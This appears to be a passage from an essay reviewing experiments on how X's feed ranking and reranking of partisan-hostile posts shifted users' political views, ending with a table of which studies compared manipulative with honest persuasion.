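*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) suggests a reason. In 2023, the researchers randomly assigned nearly 5,000 active American users of X to a ranked or chronological feed for seven weeks. People who switched from the chronological feed to the ranked one became more conservative in their policy priorities and in their views on the war in Ukraine and the criminal investigations into Trump. People who switched the other way didn't become less conservative. The ranked feed had led people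 to follow conservative activists, and they kept following those accounts after the ranking stopped. The Facebook and Instagram experiment, which only turned ranking off, would have missed an effect like this.

The X experiment is strong evidence that a feed can push opinion in one direction, and that the effect can continue after the ranking that caused it is removed. But neither switch significantly affected which party people identified with, and people's policy priorities can change because they have new beliefs about which problems are urgent.

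It is also unclear how much of the push came from users' weaknesses. The ranked feed promoted conservative posts and demoted posts from traditional news organisations. Conservative posts may have provoked more reactions, the most active users may have been conservative, or X's staff may have favoured certain accounts. In February 2023, the newsletter Platformer reported that engineers had multiplied the reach of Musk's posts by a thousand. An experiment could separate these causes by ranking the same posts either by predicted reactions or by users' stated preferences, without favouring any account.

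In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues reordered the X feeds of 1,256 people for ten days during the 2024 presidential campaign. They moved posts that expressed partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes up for some people and down for others. Feelings towards the opposing party changed by about 2 points on a 100-point scale, with no detectable difference between Democrats and Republicans.

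We would expect this if both parties' supporters were about equally susceptible to hostile content. It doesn't show that hostility leaves each side's share of support unchanged, because people can come to dislike the other party more without changing sides. Hostile posts might still win more undecided people over to one party than to the other.

### Which studies compare manipulation with honesty

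The table shows which of these studies could measure what manipulation adds on each side.

| Study | Did it test opposed positions? | Did it compare manipulative and honest methods? |
|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues, United States | Yes | No |
| Lin and colleagues, Canada and Poland | Yes | Partly, by removing facts |
| Lin and colleagues, psychedelics | Yes, but strong supporters and opponents each heard only one side | No |
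| Costello and colleagues, 2024 | No | No |
| Costello and colleagues, 2026 | Yes | Yes, but only by requiring accuracy |
| Huszár and colleagues | Yes, by comparing parties' reach | No |
| Milli and colleagues | Not as a test of persuasion | Partly, by ranking posts by reactions or by stated preferences |
| Guess and colleagues | No, it compared ranked and chronological feeds | No |
| Gauthier and colleagues | No, it compared ranked and chronological feeds | No |
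| Piccardi and colleagues | No, but it compared effects on both parties' supporters | No, it varied the amount of hostile content |

Only the 2026 conspiracy experiments and the Canadian and Polish election experiments allow even a rough calculation of *D*. The conspiracy experiments measured belief in particular theories, and the election experiments measured preferences between candidates. None of the studies compared manipulative with honest persuasion for two opposed values and then measured how much people cared about each value.
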